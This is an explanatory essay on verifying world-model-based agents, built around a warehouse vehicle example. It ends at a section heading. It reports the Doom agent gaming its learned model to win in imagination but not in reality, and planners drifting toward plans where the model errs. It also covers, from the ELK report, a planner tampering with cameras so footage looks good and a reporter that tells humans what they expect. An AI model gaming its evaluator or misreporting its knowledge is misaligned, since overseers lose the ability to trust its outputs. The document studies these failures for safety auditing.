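# Verifying large world models: what can be checked about a model-based agent, and why size makes it hard

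## World models, policies and the properties to be checked

A world model is a network trained to predict what follows from the current situation and a chosen action. A model-based agent is a machine or program that uses these predictions to choose its actions, or that learned to act by practising on them. Researchers have built such agents for board games, video games and robots, mostly because practice inside a model is cheaper and safer than practice in the world. Verifying an agent means establishing, by mathematical proof or by evidence with a known margin of error, that it has a stated property, such as that a vehicle slows down near people.

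In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it first, according to *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026). World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such models, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI, since video generators, physics engines and robot controllers all now go by the name. For checking an agent, the useful sense is the narrow one, a model that takes an action as input and predicts its consequence.

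These agents can look more transparent than they are, because engineers can often turn the predictions into pictures, and people can easily mistake a picture of the next few seconds for an account of what the agent will do. The networks have also grown to hundreds of millions of parameters, the values learned in training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

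### One decision, from the camera to the wheels

As an invented example, a warehouse vehicle has a colour camera with 128 by 128 pixels and a world model with 200 million parameters. Ten times a second, its planner compares 500 candidate action sequences by their predicted results and picks one. Each sequence has 15 steps of a tenth of a second, so it reaches 1.5 seconds ahead. The operator's one firm rule is that the vehicle must move at 0.5 m/s or slower whenever a person is within 2 m.

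A decision begins with an image, which for the computer is 49,152 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. A separate network, the encoder, turns them into the latent state, a much shorter vector that represents the situation in the world model. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 192 numbers. A single image cannot show whether the person in it is walking or standing still, so many designs also keep information from earlier moments. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent tested on more than 150 tasks. DreamerV3 joins the encoding of the current image to a recurrent state, a second vector that the network updates at every step from its own previous value, the previous encoding and the last action.

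Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, put the general scheme into two lines:

zₜ = h(images up to time t, actions before time t)

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

The function h is the encoder with its memory, z is the latent state, a is the action, and the hat marks a prediction. The function f is the dynamics network, which takes the latent state and a candidate action, such as a slight left turn at 1.2 m/s, and predicts the latent state a tenth of a second later. The planner feeds each prediction back into f with the next action, for 15 steps in all. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. After the first step, f works from the model's own output with no camera image to correct it, so errors accumulate as the rollout gets longer.

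A reward predictor then scores each predicted state. In the vehicle, progress towards the loading bay raises the score and speed near a person lowers it. Fifteen steps do not cover the rest of the trip, so a value predictor estimates the total score after the last step. The planner adds this estimate to the step scores for each of the 500 sequences, picks the sequence with the highest total, sends its first action to the motors and discards the rest. A tenth of a second later it starts over with a new image. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

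The vehicle computes 7,500 predicted steps for each decision. That number is not unusual, though the vehicle uses a much larger network for each step than most agents do. TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), rolls out 512 sequences of three steps and refines them six times, for a total of about 9,200 predicted steps.

The vehicle also has a decoder, which turns a latent state back into something a person can read, usually an image. The operator can use it to watch the predicted images for any of the 500 sequences. The vehicle does not use the decoder to make decisions, so removing it from the finished vehicle would not change how it drives.

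The speed rule is not written explicitly into any part of the chain. It takes effect only if the encoder represents the person, the dynamics network predicts that person's movement correctly, the reward predictor gives fast driving nearby a lower score, and at least one of the 500 sequences is slow enough. Even then, the search can miss the best plan. Maes and colleagues point out that their planner, which samples sequences at random and concentrates on the better ones, is not generally guaranteed to find the optimum.

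### Agents that plan and agents that only practised

Many model-based agents do not search once deployed. DreamerV3, for example, uses its world model to train a policy network, which maps latent states directly to actions. During training, the agent starts from recorded situations, rolls the model forward for 16 steps, and adjusts the policy network to increase the predicted return. This is called learning in imagination. In the real environment, the agent draws its actions from the policy network "without lookahead planning" (Hafner et al.).

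*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which popularised the term, also did without search. Its car-racing agent computed steering, acceleration and braking by multiplying the latent state and the recurrent state by one table of weights, which it learned in the game itself. A second agent, for the shooter game Doom, trained entirely inside its world model, where an agent can also learn to exploit the model's errors (see "Playing the Model, Not the Game" in *AI Finds A Way (2026)*).

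The two designs require different checks. In an agent that plans, behaviour depends on the encoder, the dynamics network, the reward and value predictors and the search working together, so retraining the dynamics network changes the behaviour immediately. The same image can also lead to different actions because the search samples at random. In an agent that used the world model only for practice, any errors in the model have already passed into the policy network's parameters. Engineers can still run the world model forward and inspect the images it predicts, but the agent does not use these rollouts to choose its actions.

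An agent that practises in a world model no longer needs the model's rollouts after training, but it may still need other parts of the model. DreamerV3's policy network takes the model's state as its input, so the encoder and the recurrent network still run at every step. Maes and colleagues' statement that such agents no longer require the world model after training is therefore misleading. An auditor who received only the policy network could not interpret its inputs without the encoder and the recurrent network.

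The division is also not strict, because agents that plan can use learned policies and value estimates too. TD-MPC2 plans, but 24 of its 512 candidate sequences come from a policy network, and a value predictor estimates the return beyond the third step. MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, searches a tree of possible moves, guided by a network that proposes moves and estimates values.

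### World models with and without pictures

DreamerV3's predictions can be viewed as images because its world model is trained to reconstruct the camera image from its state, and the reconstruction error is part of the training loss. Given five frames of a maze or a four-legged robot and the full list of actions, the model predicted the next 45 frames without receiving any more images.

According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero's latent state does not have to contain enough information to rebuild the observation, or match the true state of the environment. Training only requires the model to predict rewards, values and moves accurately. Hansen and colleagues also left the decoder out of TD-MPC2, arguing that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control. LeWorldModel belongs to a third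 family, the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These models predict the encoding of the next image and compare it with that image's actual encoding, so they never output pixels.

Researchers have fitted decoders to such models anyway. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder on five games. Playing strength stayed about the same, slightly higher in Go and Gomoku and mixed on Atari, so a readable model need not be a weaker one. But because the decoder was trained with the model, its error helped shape the latent state, and the readable model therefore differed from the one trained without a decoder.

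Maes and colleagues trained their decoder only as a diagnostic, so it did not influence the world model. Its pictures showed the overall scene but lost the angle of a robot's gripper. Pictures alone cannot show whether such a detail is missing from the latent state or the decoder failed to recover it, but a second test suggests that the latent state lacked the angle. A probe, a small model trained to read one chosen quantity out of the latent state, recovered the angle with a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.92 for a competing model whose encoder was trained on about 124 million images.

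The warehouse vehicle plans at run time, as TD-MPC2 does, and its decoder was used in training, as DreamerV3's was, so it is about as favourable a case for reading predictions as an auditor can expect.

### How large these networks are

The car-racing agent of 2018 had 4,348,547 parameters for vision, 422,368 for dynamics and 867 for the controller that turned states into actions. The controller had 288 inputs, 32 from the latent state and 256 from the recurrent state. Each input had one weight for each of the three outputs, and each output had one offset, which gives 867. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019), which reused the design, splits the vision part into an encoder of 755,744 parameters and a decoder of 3,592,803. The decoder held about three quarters of the agent's parameters and was not used while the agent drove.

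Ha and Schmidhuber reported that typical agents without a world model had between a thousand and a million parameters at the time. Sizes have since grown unevenly, by one or two orders of magnitude. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives sizes for DreamerV3 and two rivals: TWISTER, which uses a transformer (the type of network behind language models), and R2I, which uses a different kind of sequence network.

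| World model | Stated parameters | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Car-racing agent (2018) | 4.8 million, of which 0.42 million for dynamics | Ha and Schmidhuber |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 12 to 400 million | Hafner and colleagues |
| TD-MPC2 (2023) | 1 to 317 million | Hansen and colleagues |
| LeWorldModel (2026) | 15 million: encoder about 5, dynamics about 10 | Maes and colleagues |
| DreamerV3, as configured in 2026 | 8.7 to 200.7 million | *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* |
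| TWISTER, as configured in 2026 | 15.9 to 58.8 million | the same |
| R2I, as configured in 2026 | 11.6 to 92.8 million | the same |

The vehicle's 200 million parameters are the default size in DreamerV3's official code, according to the settings listed in *ForagerSim* (2026), a test of navigation in large simulated worlds. Its experiments used a version with 12 million parameters, along with an agent that had no world model and a policy network of only two layers of 64 units.

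Policies tend to be much smaller than the models they depend on. In *CoDreamer* (2024), a variant of Dreamer for several cooperating agents, the policy network has 1.6 million parameters and the world model has 16 or 22 million. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) used a network with 16 inputs, 10 hidden units and 3 outputs to drive the same race car, a total of 203 parameters excluding the encoder that supplied the inputs.

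An agent's total parameter count can mislead readers about where the parameters are. In the 5,389,930-parameter TD-MPC2 agent that Hansen and colleagues itemise, the dynamics network, which predicts the next state, has 843,264 parameters (16 per cent), and the value predictors have 3,156,985 (59 per cent). Someone who took "the world model" to mean only the dynamics network would therefore leave most of the agent unexamined.

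The same paper shows why builders keep making models larger. On a set of 80 tasks, the average score out of 100 was 16.0 with 1 million parameters, 49.5 with 5 million, 68.0 with 48 million and 70.6 with 317 million. The last increase added 2.6 points and took more than six times as many parameters. A builder may well think that worth it, particularly if the builder doesn't have to deal with the extra difficulty of checking the larger model.

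### Accurate, interpretable, verifiable

People who vouch for a model-based agent often confuse predictive accuracy, interpretability and verifiability. Predictive accuracy is how closely the model's predictions match what happens, on a stated distribution of situations and over a stated number of steps. Both qualifications are needed. For example, a model can predict very well one step ahead and poorly fifteen steps ahead. Interpretability is how far a person can learn, from the network's internals, why it produces its outputs. Verifiability is how far someone can establish a given property with feasible resources, either by proof or by evidence with a stated error. It depends on both the system and the property, so calling a network verifiable means little unless the property is named.

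A world model can easily be accurate without being interpretable, or the reverse. The vehicle's world model might predict people's positions to within a few centimetres on last month's recordings even though no engineer could explain how. The forecast that everything keeps its present speed and direction is easy to understand, but it is wrong whenever somebody stops to look at a shelf.

A model's accuracy does not determine how easy it is to verify. A broken model that always reports a person within 2 m is useless as a predictor, yet the property "whenever a person is within 2 m, the model reports one" can be proved for it in one line. The vehicle's real model might have reported every nearby person in a year of tests, and still nobody might be able to prove, with the resources they have, that it always will.

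The last pair is less obvious. Understanding a system is sometimes no help in proving something about it, and some systems can be checked without being understood. One easily understood procedure takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Mathematicians still went more than eighty years without a proof that every starting number eventually reaches 1. By contrast, a network whose only inputs are ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible input combinations. A laptop can run through them all and settle any question about single outputs, even if nobody understands how the network works. Checking every input is impossible for the vehicle's camera, because the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits.

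### Five kinds of property

In verification, a property is a precise statement about the model or the agent, with the conditions under which it should hold. Five kinds of property cover most of what the warehouse operator might want to know. For a single system, they run from easier to harder to prove. The order can change between systems, because a hard kind of property may be easier to prove for a tiny controller than an easy kind is for a huge one.

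The easiest kind of property to check concerns prediction error on a distribution. For example, over situations drawn at random from the warehouse's recordings, the predicted position of the nearest person 15 steps ahead is off by less than 20 cm on average. Anyone with enough recordings can estimate this error and attach a margin of error. However, the average can stay below 20 cm even if the person disappears in one rollout in a thousand, and the estimate stops applying when the operator moves the shelves. Prediction error also doesn't translate directly into behaviour, since Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found agents that earned high rewards with inaccurate rollouts.

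Robustness around one input is harder to check. The check starts from a single camera image in which a person stands 1.8 m away, with the planner's random draws fixed. The property holds if the commanded speed stays at or below 0.5 m/s for every image whose colour values are all within 2 units of the original's, on a scale from 0 to 255. The number of such images has about 34,000 digits, which is far too many to test, so the property has to be proved. The set of images is easy to define, but the result holds only for that one scene, and the camera delivers the next image a tenth of a second later.

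A rule on single actions can cover every scene instead of one, for example by requiring a commanded speed of at most 0.5 m/s for every image that shows a person within 2 m. This is harder to check because the set of images is larger and because the condition concerns the warehouse, while the network receives only pixels. World Labs makes the same distinction between the state of the world and the observations that reach an agent. Nobody can specify the set of images that show a person within 2 m, because that would require a perfect person detector, which nobody has. A proof has to either get the distance from another sensor or cover an approximation of the set, in which case the difference between the approximation and the true set has to be addressed by argument rather than proof.

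Another property to check is the safety of the closed loop, meaning the vehicle and its surroundings as each responds to the other over time. Suppose the vehicle travels at 1.5 m/s, can slow by 1 m/s every second, and meets someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. Suppose also that it obeys the rule on single actions and commands 0.5 m/s as soon as the distance falls to 2 m. It reaches the person about three quarters of a second later, still moving at more than 0.7 m/s, so it has broken the operator's rule for that whole time even though every command was correct. To keep the operator's rule, it would have had to start braking at 4.5 m, or at 4.8 m allowing for the tenth of a second between decisions.

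A closed-loop property therefore ranges over whole histories, including everything the people in them might do. It also needs an assumption about how those people behave. If someone may step out from behind a rack 1 m ahead, no vehicle can brake in time to keep the rule unless it crawls past the end of every rack. The property is incomplete until the operator decides whether to assume that nobody steps out that close or to require the vehicle to crawl.

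The hardest requirement to state is that the agent behave well in situations nobody listed. For example, a person may be lying on the floor, a mirror leaning against a wall may show what looks like a second aisle, or a worker may be carrying a panel that hides everything but their feet. Once an engineer writes down one of these situations and tests for it, it is no longer an example of an unlisted one. The requirement is not yet a property in the strict sense, because it doesn't specify the conditions under which it applies. The operator can't supply the set of situations a proof must cover or the distribution a sample must come from.

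## Reading the agent's predictions

A warehouse vehicle that plans makes predictions before it moves, even in situations nobody could have listed in advance. An operator who can read those predictions can stop a bad plan before the vehicle carries it out. An agent that maps camera images directly to motor commands gives the operator no predictions to check. In IBM's *Beyond language*, Anuradha Bhamidipaty, an engineer who works on world models for industrial equipment, gives the example of a logistics manager who could compare the simulated results of rerouting a shipment or switching suppliers before doing either.

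### LeCun's case for planning under guardrails

The best-known advocate of this idea is Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes his design. The design has six modules, according to *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary by Meta AI, his employer at the time. They include a world model, a cost module that scores predicted outcomes and an actor that proposes actions. All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to a plan would change its score, and use that to improve the plan.

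In *World Models: Enabling the next AI revolution* (2026), his slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun contrasts two ways to build an agent. One kind maps a state directly to an action and has no way to imagine what the action will do. He puts agents based on language models in this group. The other kind searches for actions whose predicted consequences accomplish the task, and pays a guardrail cost for predicted states that break a safety rule. With H for the number of steps, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

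T(ẑ_H) + G(ẑ₁) + G(ẑ₂) + … + G(ẑ_H)

T measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal, and G is the guardrail cost of a single predicted state. For the warehouse vehicle, G could be zero in most states and very large when a person is within 2 m and the speed is above 0.5 m/s.

On this view, a rule that an agent learned in training is only a tendency and may fail on inputs unlike the training data. A rule in G enters every decision, even in situations nobody thought of, and the operator can change 2 m to 3 m without retraining the agent. LeCun (2024) summed this up in an earlier set of slides as safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". He returned to the subject in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, he expects objective-driven systems to assess safety constraints before they act.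 He conceded that this is not simple to build, but thinks engineering can solve it.

LeCun is right that an explicit guardrail puts the rule where people can find, read and change it. But G takes the predicted latent state as its input, so it depends on the encoder and the dynamics network just as the reward predictor does. G also has to extract the distance to the person from that state. Nobody can write that step by hand, because the numbers in a latent state have no labels, so G has to contain its own trained network. Retraining the world model can change what the numbers mean, and engineers would then have to retrain and retest G.

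Adding the costs together also lets a large enough gain in T outweigh G. A planner can avoid this by rejecting every plan that breaks the rule, but it then needs an emergency action for when all 500 plans break it.

In the Brown slides, LeCun lists video generators among the things that world models should not be, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) argues that a good representation drops the details that nobody can predict. His case for world models therefore doesn't depend on people looking at pictures. Dropping those details should worry an auditor a little, because a detail can be both unpredictable and important. In the warehouse, for example, it matters whether a worker will step back into the aisle, and that is about as hard to predict as anything there.

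### What to record, decode and compare

An operator who wants to read the agent's predictions needs a log. At every decision, the vehicle should save the camera image, the latent state with its recurrent part, the planner's random seed, the winning plan with its scores, and the action the motors carried out. With this log and the exact version of the parameters, an engineer can later recompute all 500 rollouts. The uncompressed camera images take up about 14 gigabytes per eight-hour shift, while the decoded images of every rollout would take up about 106 terabytes. The engineer can use the saved scores to check the recomputed ones, because some processors give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation.

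The next step is to decode the winning plan and a few of the losing ones. The best plan that brakes is usually worth including. If its score was close to the winner's, the agent nearly chose to brake, and a small change in the scene might have changed the decision.

Reviewers then need two samples of decisions. A random sample lets them estimate how often the predicted images look wrong. A targeted sample, of decisions with a person within 5 m or with two plans almost tied, finds more problems per hour of viewing. Reviewers should keep the two samples separate, because the targeted one can't be used to estimate how often problems occur overall.

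The predictions are hard to compare with what happened because the vehicle replans after every action, so the predicted 1.5 seconds almost never take place as predicted. An engineer can instead feed the actions the vehicle took into the world model and compare the result with the later camera images. This tests the dynamics network, but not the predictions for the plans that the planner chose. To test those, the engineer has to have the vehicle carry out whole plans on a closed track, without replanning, and compare each plan's predicted score with the score it achieves. The track test is worth the trouble because predictions for chosen plans have a kind of error that the first test misses.

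### Too many frames to watch

The warehouse planner predicts 75,000 frames a second, or about 2.16 billion in an eight-hour shift. A person watching 25 frames a second without a break would need 1,000 days to see them all. Watching only the winning plans would still take 120 hours, because a shift produces 288,000 of them and each lasts 1.5 seconds.

Sampling makes the work manageable if the problem is common enough. If one winning plan in a thousand is visibly bad, a random sample of 3,000 clips has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad plan, and a reviewer can watch the sample in 75 minutes. But the reviewer sees the clips after the shift, when the vehicle has already acted. No person could stop a bad plan beforehand, because they would have to judge it within a tenth of a second.

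A program could check the predictions instead, by estimating the distance to the nearest person in every predicted frame and rejecting the plan if the vehicle is going too fast. This program would be LeCun's guardrail, and its reliability would depend on how accurately a second network interprets the frames the first one predicts. People would still be useful for checking a sample of the second network's output.

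### What the decoder leaves out or adds

The planner scores the latent state, not the decoded image, so the image can omit something that affects the score or show something that the latent state does not contain.

Decoders can omit objects because engineers typically train them to keep the average difference between their pixels and the real ones small. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, a raised hand five pixels across takes up 25 of 16,384 pixels, or 0.15 per cent, so leaving it out barely increases the error. Ha and Schmidhuber saw the same problem with larger objects. Their Doom agent had to dodge fireballs from monsters across a room, and its decoded frames did not always show the right number of monsters.

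The opposite fault, in which the decoder adds detail that the latent state doesn't record, is harder to notice. If nearly every training image showed pallets at the end of an aisle, the decoder can learn to draw one there regardless of the latent state. The resulting picture looks better than a blurred one but deserves less trust. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, warns that the apparent precision of world-model predictions encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

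An auditor can test for omissions without understanding the network by searching for two latent states that decode to nearly the same picture but receive clearly different scores from the planner. Any such pair shows that the score depends on something missing from the picture. The search should begin with states from the vehicle's own logs. An optimiser can also construct such pairs by altering a latent state while holding the picture fixed, but the altered state may never occur in driving.

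A probe can help identify details that the decoder added to the picture. If the picture shows a pallet but a well-tested probe finds no trace of one in the latent state, the decoder probably added it, though the probe may have missed information that was there. Methods that trace how the network itself uses its latent state can reduce this uncertainty.

### One plan in one situation

Even a perfect picture shows only the model's prediction for one list of actions from one starting point. It doesn't show what the vehicle would do if the person stood 30 cm further left, or even what it will do next in the same scene, since the planner may choose differently a tenth of a second later. The images also stop after 1.5 seconds, and only the value estimate, a single number, covers the rest of the trip.

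One might hope that a prediction at least speaks for scenes that look almost the same. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, give a way to check this. They take a recorded history and a visually disturbed copy of it, for example a blurred one, and roll both forward under the same actions. Then they measure the distance d between the two predicted trajectories. If e is the prediction error from the clean history and e′ the error from the disturbed one, they prove that

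|e′ − e| ≤ d

A similar limit applies to how much the disturbance can change the predicted cost of each candidate plan. If the best plan's predicted cost is lower than every other plan's by more than the two plans' limits combined, the disturbance can't change the planner's choice. If the gap is smaller, the planner may pick a different plan for what a person would call the same scene. In experiments on four control tasks, the distance helped predict how much cost such a switch would add.

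This helps find decisions that depend on a visual detail, but it requires scoring every candidate twice, so An and colleagues apply it after the run. A small d doesn't show that the predictions are right, because both trajectories can have the same large error.

### Why the winning plan looks better than it is

A planner picks the plan with the highest estimated score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimated it. Picking the highest of many estimates favours overestimates, even if the model is unbiased.

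Suppose that all 500 plans are equally good and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which here is the one with the largest positive error. With 500 plans, that error is about 3.0 s on average. It is about 2.5 s with 100 plans and 3.9 s with 10,000, so it grows slowly with the number of plans.

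Suppose that every plan in the warehouse passes a person at exactly 2.0 m, that the errors in the predicted distances have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and that the planner picks the plan with the widest predicted gap. That plan will show a gap of about 2.3 m. An auditor who checked the model on randomly chosen plans would correctly find no bias, but an operator who watched the winning plans would see predicted gaps about 30 cm wider than the real ones.

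Real plans differ in quality, and this softens the effect. If the true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation q, the winner's expected exaggeration becomes

m · s² / √(q² + s²)

where m is 3.0 for 500 plans. With true differences three times as large as the errors, the exaggeration falls to about 1.0 s. Errors that all plans share matter less for the choice too. If the encoder places the person 20 cm too far away, every plan benefits and the ranking stays the same. The 20 cm are still missing on the warehouse floor, of course.

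Unequal errors, by contrast, enlarge the effect and make it dangerous. Suppose 490 of the equally good plans stay in familiar parts of the warehouse, where the model's error is s, and the other ten lead to parts that were rare in its training data, where its error is 5 s. Those ten are only 2 per cent of the candidates, but the planner will choose one of them about 96 per cent of the time, and the chosen plan will look about 7.7 s better than it is. A planner that compares many plans therefore tends to choose ones that lead where its model is least reliable, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

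### The Doom agent

Ha and Schmidhuber documented an early and clear case. In their version of Doom, the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to a maximum of 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a world model on them to predict the next latent state and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a controller that survived as long as possible inside the model. Like a planner, the algorithm favoured whatever scored well in the model, but it chose among controllers instead of plans.

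In the first experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing during some runs. If a fireball started to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in the actual game. Finding them did not require a large controller, as the published one has 1,088 parameters. But the agent could read the hidden state of the network that ran the imagined game, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

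To counter this, they made the imagined game more random by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the model samples among possible next states. They trained agents at five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
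| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the agent survived almost the full minute in imagination but did slightly worse in reality than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. Someone watching the decoded frames would have seen an agent in no danger. The imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the model had stopped sampling futures in which fireballs appear, so the agent had nothing to exploit. The extinguished fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the agent had to move in a particular way to find that fault.

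In the middle rows, the imagined score was higher than the real one at a temperature of 1.00 and lower at 1.15, so an imagined score is not a reliable upper or lower limit on the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a setting to tune, and only the scores in the real game showed that 1.15 was the best of the five. A warehouse operator who tuned a vehicle this way would also need real trials.

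### Ensembles and pessimism

Later remedies target the unequal errors directly. An ensemble is a set of world models trained separately on the same data. Averaging the predictions of five models reduces the independent part of the error by a factor of √5, so the plan chosen from 500 equally good ones looks 1.4 s better than it is, instead of 3.0 s. The warehouse vehicle would have to predict 37,500 steps per decision instead of 7,500.

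The disagreement between the models is often more useful than their average, because it gives a rough measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty in proportion to it:

adjusted score = average estimate − λ × disagreement

In the example with ten unfamiliar plans, suppose that the disagreement matches the true size of the errors and that λ is 2. The agent then chooses an unfamiliar plan about 13 times in 100 instead of 96. It also rejects some plans that were better, and if an operator raises λ far enough, the vehicle will only do what it has done before.

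Parmar describes three versions of this idea, all for agents that learn from recorded data without further practice. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. MOReL divides states into known and unknown, and ends the rollout with a penalty when it reaches an unknown state. COMBO lowers the value estimates for unfamiliar behaviour and does not need an explicit measure of uncertainty.

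All of this depends on the model, or the set of models, being uncertain where its predictions are likely to be wrong. Five networks that were never trained on a forklift carrying glass may all make nearly the same wrong prediction about one, and the penalty is then close to zero. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that models with uncertainty estimates help to some extent but don't solve the problem. LeCun, in his conversation with Manyika, also wants systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are, but he was discussing curiosity and recommends taking the uncertain action to see what happens. That is good advice for a scientist or an infant with a toy, but a vehicle near people should avoid uncertain actions.

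The auditor should therefore use the track test to measure prediction errors on winning plans, and report them separately from errors on random plans. If the two figures are close, selection is doing little harm on that track. A large gap means the predicted images the operator sees are systematically too good.

### When the picture is right and the plan is still bad

Predicted images can also mislead when neither the model nor the decoder has made an error, and this case is worse. Suppose that one of the 500 plans turns the vehicle so that a nearby person leaves the camera's view. The predicted images show shelves and an empty floor, which is what the camera will record. If the reward predictor learned to penalise speed only when a person is visible, it gives this plan a good score for driving fast. The recurrent state may still represent the person, but the images don't show this.

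*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem of getting information out of a model when its predictions don't show it. In the paper's example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that the footage looks good whatever is really happening. The model may represent the tampering, since it has to account for it to predict the footage correctly.

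The natural approach is to train another network, called a reporter, that takes the model's latent state as input and answers a question such as "is anyone within 2 m?". People supply the correct answers for a large set of cases in which they know them. But two very different reporters can do equally well on those cases. One, the direct translator, reports what the model represents. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage doesn't show the truth, so the training data can't distinguish them, and those are the cases for which the operator wanted a reporter.

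LeCun's guardrail has the same problem. A guardrail that uses a latent state to detect whether a person is too close is a reporter, and engineers train it on labelled examples. If people labelled those examples by looking at camera images, the guardrail may have learned to detect only people who are visible to the camera.

The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the 2021 report, later offered prizes for solutions. *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's state, since a human simulator would presumably ignore much of that state. But a reporter could use the latent state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that fits the footage, and then describe that world. Its answers would vary a great deal without reporting what the model represents. Another proposal keeps a few sensors out of the model's training and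 shows their readings only to the people who write the labels. A reporter could still learn to predict those readings and answer as a person who had seen them would.

These counterexamples show only that a training method could fail, not that it usually would. A reporter that simulates a human observer has to learn how people interpret images, and for a simple question this may well be harder than reading one distance from a latent state. For more complicated questions, the simulator may be easier to learn. Nobody can settle this by argument, because it depends on the network and the question.

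Researchers have continued to work on the problem, mostly with language models. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the most common approach as some variation on asking the model what it thinks, and notes that there is no surefire way to recover what a trained system knows. A world model like the vehicle's outputs predictions rather than sentences, so its auditor can't ask it questions and needs a reporter or a probe from the start.

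The warehouse operator is nevertheless in a better position than the 2021 report assumes, because laser scanners on the ceiling can locate everybody, including people the vehicle's camera can't see. The operator can stage thousands of cases in which the camera image is misleading, with workers behind racks, just out of view or hidden by a dirty lens, and label them from the scanner data. A reporter that only simulates someone watching the camera would get these cases wrong in training. For one distance in one building, the problem is then mostly one of collecting the right data. This approach doesn't help with questions for which no independent sensor exists, or with kinds of misleading images that nobody thought to stage.

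## Testing whether the model's internal dynamics follow the world

With ceiling scanners, the warehouse operator can check whether the vehicle's latent state contains the current distance to a person. To choose a good plan, the vehicle also has to predict how that distance will change over the next 15 steps. In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider published a test for this. It needs only recorded images and actions, so an auditor can run it on any vehicle that logs both.

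### Two ways to reach the next latent state

Suppose the world is in state s and the agent takes action a. One way to get the next latent state is to let the world take its step and then encode the new camera image. The other is to encode the present image and then let the dynamics network take the step. In a faithful model, both ways give the same result. Write r(s) for the latent state that the encoder produces when the world is in state s, w for the world's own step, and f for the dynamics network. The condition is then

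f(r(s), a) = r(w(s, a)) for every state s and every action a

This condition is not enough on its own. An encoder that produced the same vector for every image would satisfy it perfectly, because the dynamics network would only have to return that vector. The definition also requires that two different states of the world never share a latent state. This requirement is strict enough that MuZero, for example, can fail it and still play well.

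Nobody can try every state and action, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure how closely the two results agree on recorded episodes. They call the measure latent rollout consistency, or LRC. For rollouts of k steps, their formula simplifies to

LRC(k) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

Both sums run over the test episodes. Here z is the latent state encoded from the real images after k steps, ẑ is the model's prediction of it, and z̄ is the average of z over all episodes. A faithful model scores 100 per cent at every k. A score of zero means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score means they are worse.

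The procedure has five steps:

1. A random controller runs the system for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, and a log keeps every image and action. Random actions reach many situations that a skilled agent would avoid.
2. The encoder turns each recording into a series of latent states, which serve as the correct answers.
3. The dynamics network receives only the first latent state of each episode and the recorded actions, and produces a rollout from them.
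4. The tester computes LRC separately for each rollout length.
5. Probes try to read the physical state out of the latent states, because an encoder that discards information can make its own predictions easy.

An and colleagues guard against the same loophole in their own rollout test by checking that different states still produce different predictions. For the warehouse vehicle, 1,000 logged clips of 15 steps each would require 15,000 predictions, as many as the vehicle makes in two decisions.

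### What three agents scored

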